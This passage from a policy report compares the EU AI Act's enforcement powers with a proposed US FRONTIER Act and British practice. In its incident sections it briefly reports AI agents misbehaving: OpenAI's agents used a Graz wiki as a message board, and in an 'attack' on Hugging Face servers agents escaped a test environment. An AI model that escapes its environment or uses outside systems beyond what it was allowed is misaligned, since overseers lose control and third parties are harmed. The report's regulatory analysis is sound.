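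The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs the Code. A signatory can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, while Meta has to show that its own methods are good enough. Signing also saves paperwork and makes the Commission's expectations clearer, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But a signatory that neglects its safeguards can still be in breach of Article 55.

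### What can the Commission do to a developer?

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the European Commission's four main powers. The Commission can request documents and information. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can order a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving a misleading answer to an information request or refusing access to a model can by itself lead to a fine.

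*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets the rules on access. Evaluators may get access to the model weights, the source code, and the computers that host the model, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which protects confidential test questions.

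When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The FRONTIER Act sets no such period for its assessors.

Under Article 92, the Commission evaluates a model when the developer's documents don't establish whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The EU does not examine every model before release, whereas Representative Gottheimer's bill would make that check routine.

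Before ordering a developer to act, the Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that then become binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The American emergency power requires only the danger, so it can also be used when a model turns out to be dangerous even though its developer followed every rule.

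The fines also work differently. For one violation by a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $1.5 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary limit of $1 million a day, the same company's fines would take more than four years to reach that amount. For a company with $100 million in revenue, the American maximum would exceed the European one after about three weeks.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, left the general-purpose duties and the 10^25 presumption in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

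### How has the Commission used its powers?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper training-data summaries.

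A small incident in Austria then tested the reporting duty. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report, but did not say when. Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. If so, the company may have reported late, though it is unclear whether misuse of a wiki counts as a "serious" incident.

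On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control.

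In a second round of questions on 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed reports but that she still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

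This is useful evidence for Congress. A legal duty made companies produce reports and gave officials grounds to ask for more, which is better than waiting for companies to volunteer information. But the companies could not report information they didn't have.

Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but doesn't specify who must do it. The firmer expectation of outside evaluators comes from the Code, so Virkkunen's statement that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts is slightly too strong.

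### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and one of the two models involved was an internal prototype. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover such cases.

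The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to leave the test environment. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies to an escape.

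The better reading is that a developer that intends to sell a model in Europe has duties while it is still training it. Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. If the second model in the attack was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would not cover OpenAI's work with that model either. The hardest case is a prototype that a company never intends to release, and no court has ruled on any of these questions.

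The FRONTIER Act is clearer here. Its duties apply to a developer once it begins training a model above the threshold, and they explicitly mention internal use.

### The three approaches side by side

The EU has a law in force, the American column describes a bill, and the British one describes what companies currently accept.

| | European Union | FRONTIER Act | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
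| Scope | General-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Developers that agree to take part |
| Publication | Training-data summary; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where necessary | Safety framework for large developers; transparency reports for all | Nothing compulsory; the AI Security Institute publishes some results |
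| Testing | By the developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | By the developer, with no government right of access | By a government institute before release |
| Audit | No yearly audit; the Code generally expects outside evaluators | Yearly for large developers; licensed assessors for very large ones | None |
| Incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | No duty |
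| Power to stop a model | The Commission, within the EU | The Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | None |

Only the EU gives officials a legal right to examine a model, and that right is the most important thing missing from the FRONTIER Act. The EU's penalties also increase with the size of the company.

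Only the American bill would require a yearly audit. It would also require quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks, whereas signatories of the Code send theirs to the AI Office and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Britain has no comparable powers, but it has an experienced team of government testers that publishes detailed results about named models.

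### Do the rules already protect Americans?

The European Union's obligations partly benefit Americans, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If OpenAI strengthens a filter to satisfy the AI Office, customers in Ohio will probably get the same filter. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies applying European rules everywhere because separate versions cost more. Americans can also read any training-data summary that a company publishes for Europe.

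The effect is weakest in the most dangerous cases. A model that a developer uses only inside its American offices may never reach the European market. The Commission can withdraw a model from the European market but cannot shut it down in the United States. Incident reports go to Brussels, and the Act gives American officials no right to receive them. A developer can also delay its European launch, as it could a British one.

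American policy can also interfere with European oversight. During the Fable 5 episode in June, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to the model. Even if the Commission's powers had been in force, the company could not have given European evaluators access without Washington's permission. The Commission's strongest response would have been to keep Fable 5 off the European market, where the American order had already made it unavailable.

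Even good European enforcement is a poor substitute for an American law, because Congress would be relying on foreign officials whose job is to protect Europeans and who may change their rules without asking anyone in the United States.

### Cost, vagueness and staffing

Companies have complained about the Act's cost since before its duties began. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mistral signed the Code soon afterwards, which suggests it found the general-purpose duties tolerable. Most of the Act's expense comes from its rules for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus has postponed.

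If Birch needed 20 specialists at $500,000 each to meet the systemic-risk duties, it would pay $10 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $1.2 billion it spent on research and development last year, but it equals its average annual revenue. A company with enough money to train a model subject to these duties can also afford to check it, although its investors may object to the expense.

A more serious complaint is that the obligations are vague. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Developers that don't sign have even less guidance, because they have to interpret the Act's own terms, such as "adequate" and "without undue delay". The Commission's guidelines help, but they are not binding. Defenders can reply that precise rules have gaps too. The American bill's casualty and damage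 threshold is easy to state but would exclude nearly every incident of 2026. Keeping the law general and putting the numbers in a code that experts can revise seems a reasonable compromise, provided that companies know which version applies to them.

The AI Office may also have too few people. The Next Web reported that the unit with the new powers had 36 staff, and Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Britain's institute has a much larger technical staff and no enforcement work. If five developers each released a major model every two months, the European unit would have roughly one person for each model released in a year, and the same staff would also have to handle incident reports, legal disputes and the unit's other work.

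The Commission has tried to make up for this with outside help. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, and the Commission is building secure facilities, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Part-time advisers can interpret a difficult result, but they can't replace staff who test models every week. Until the Commission has more such staff, it will depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it.
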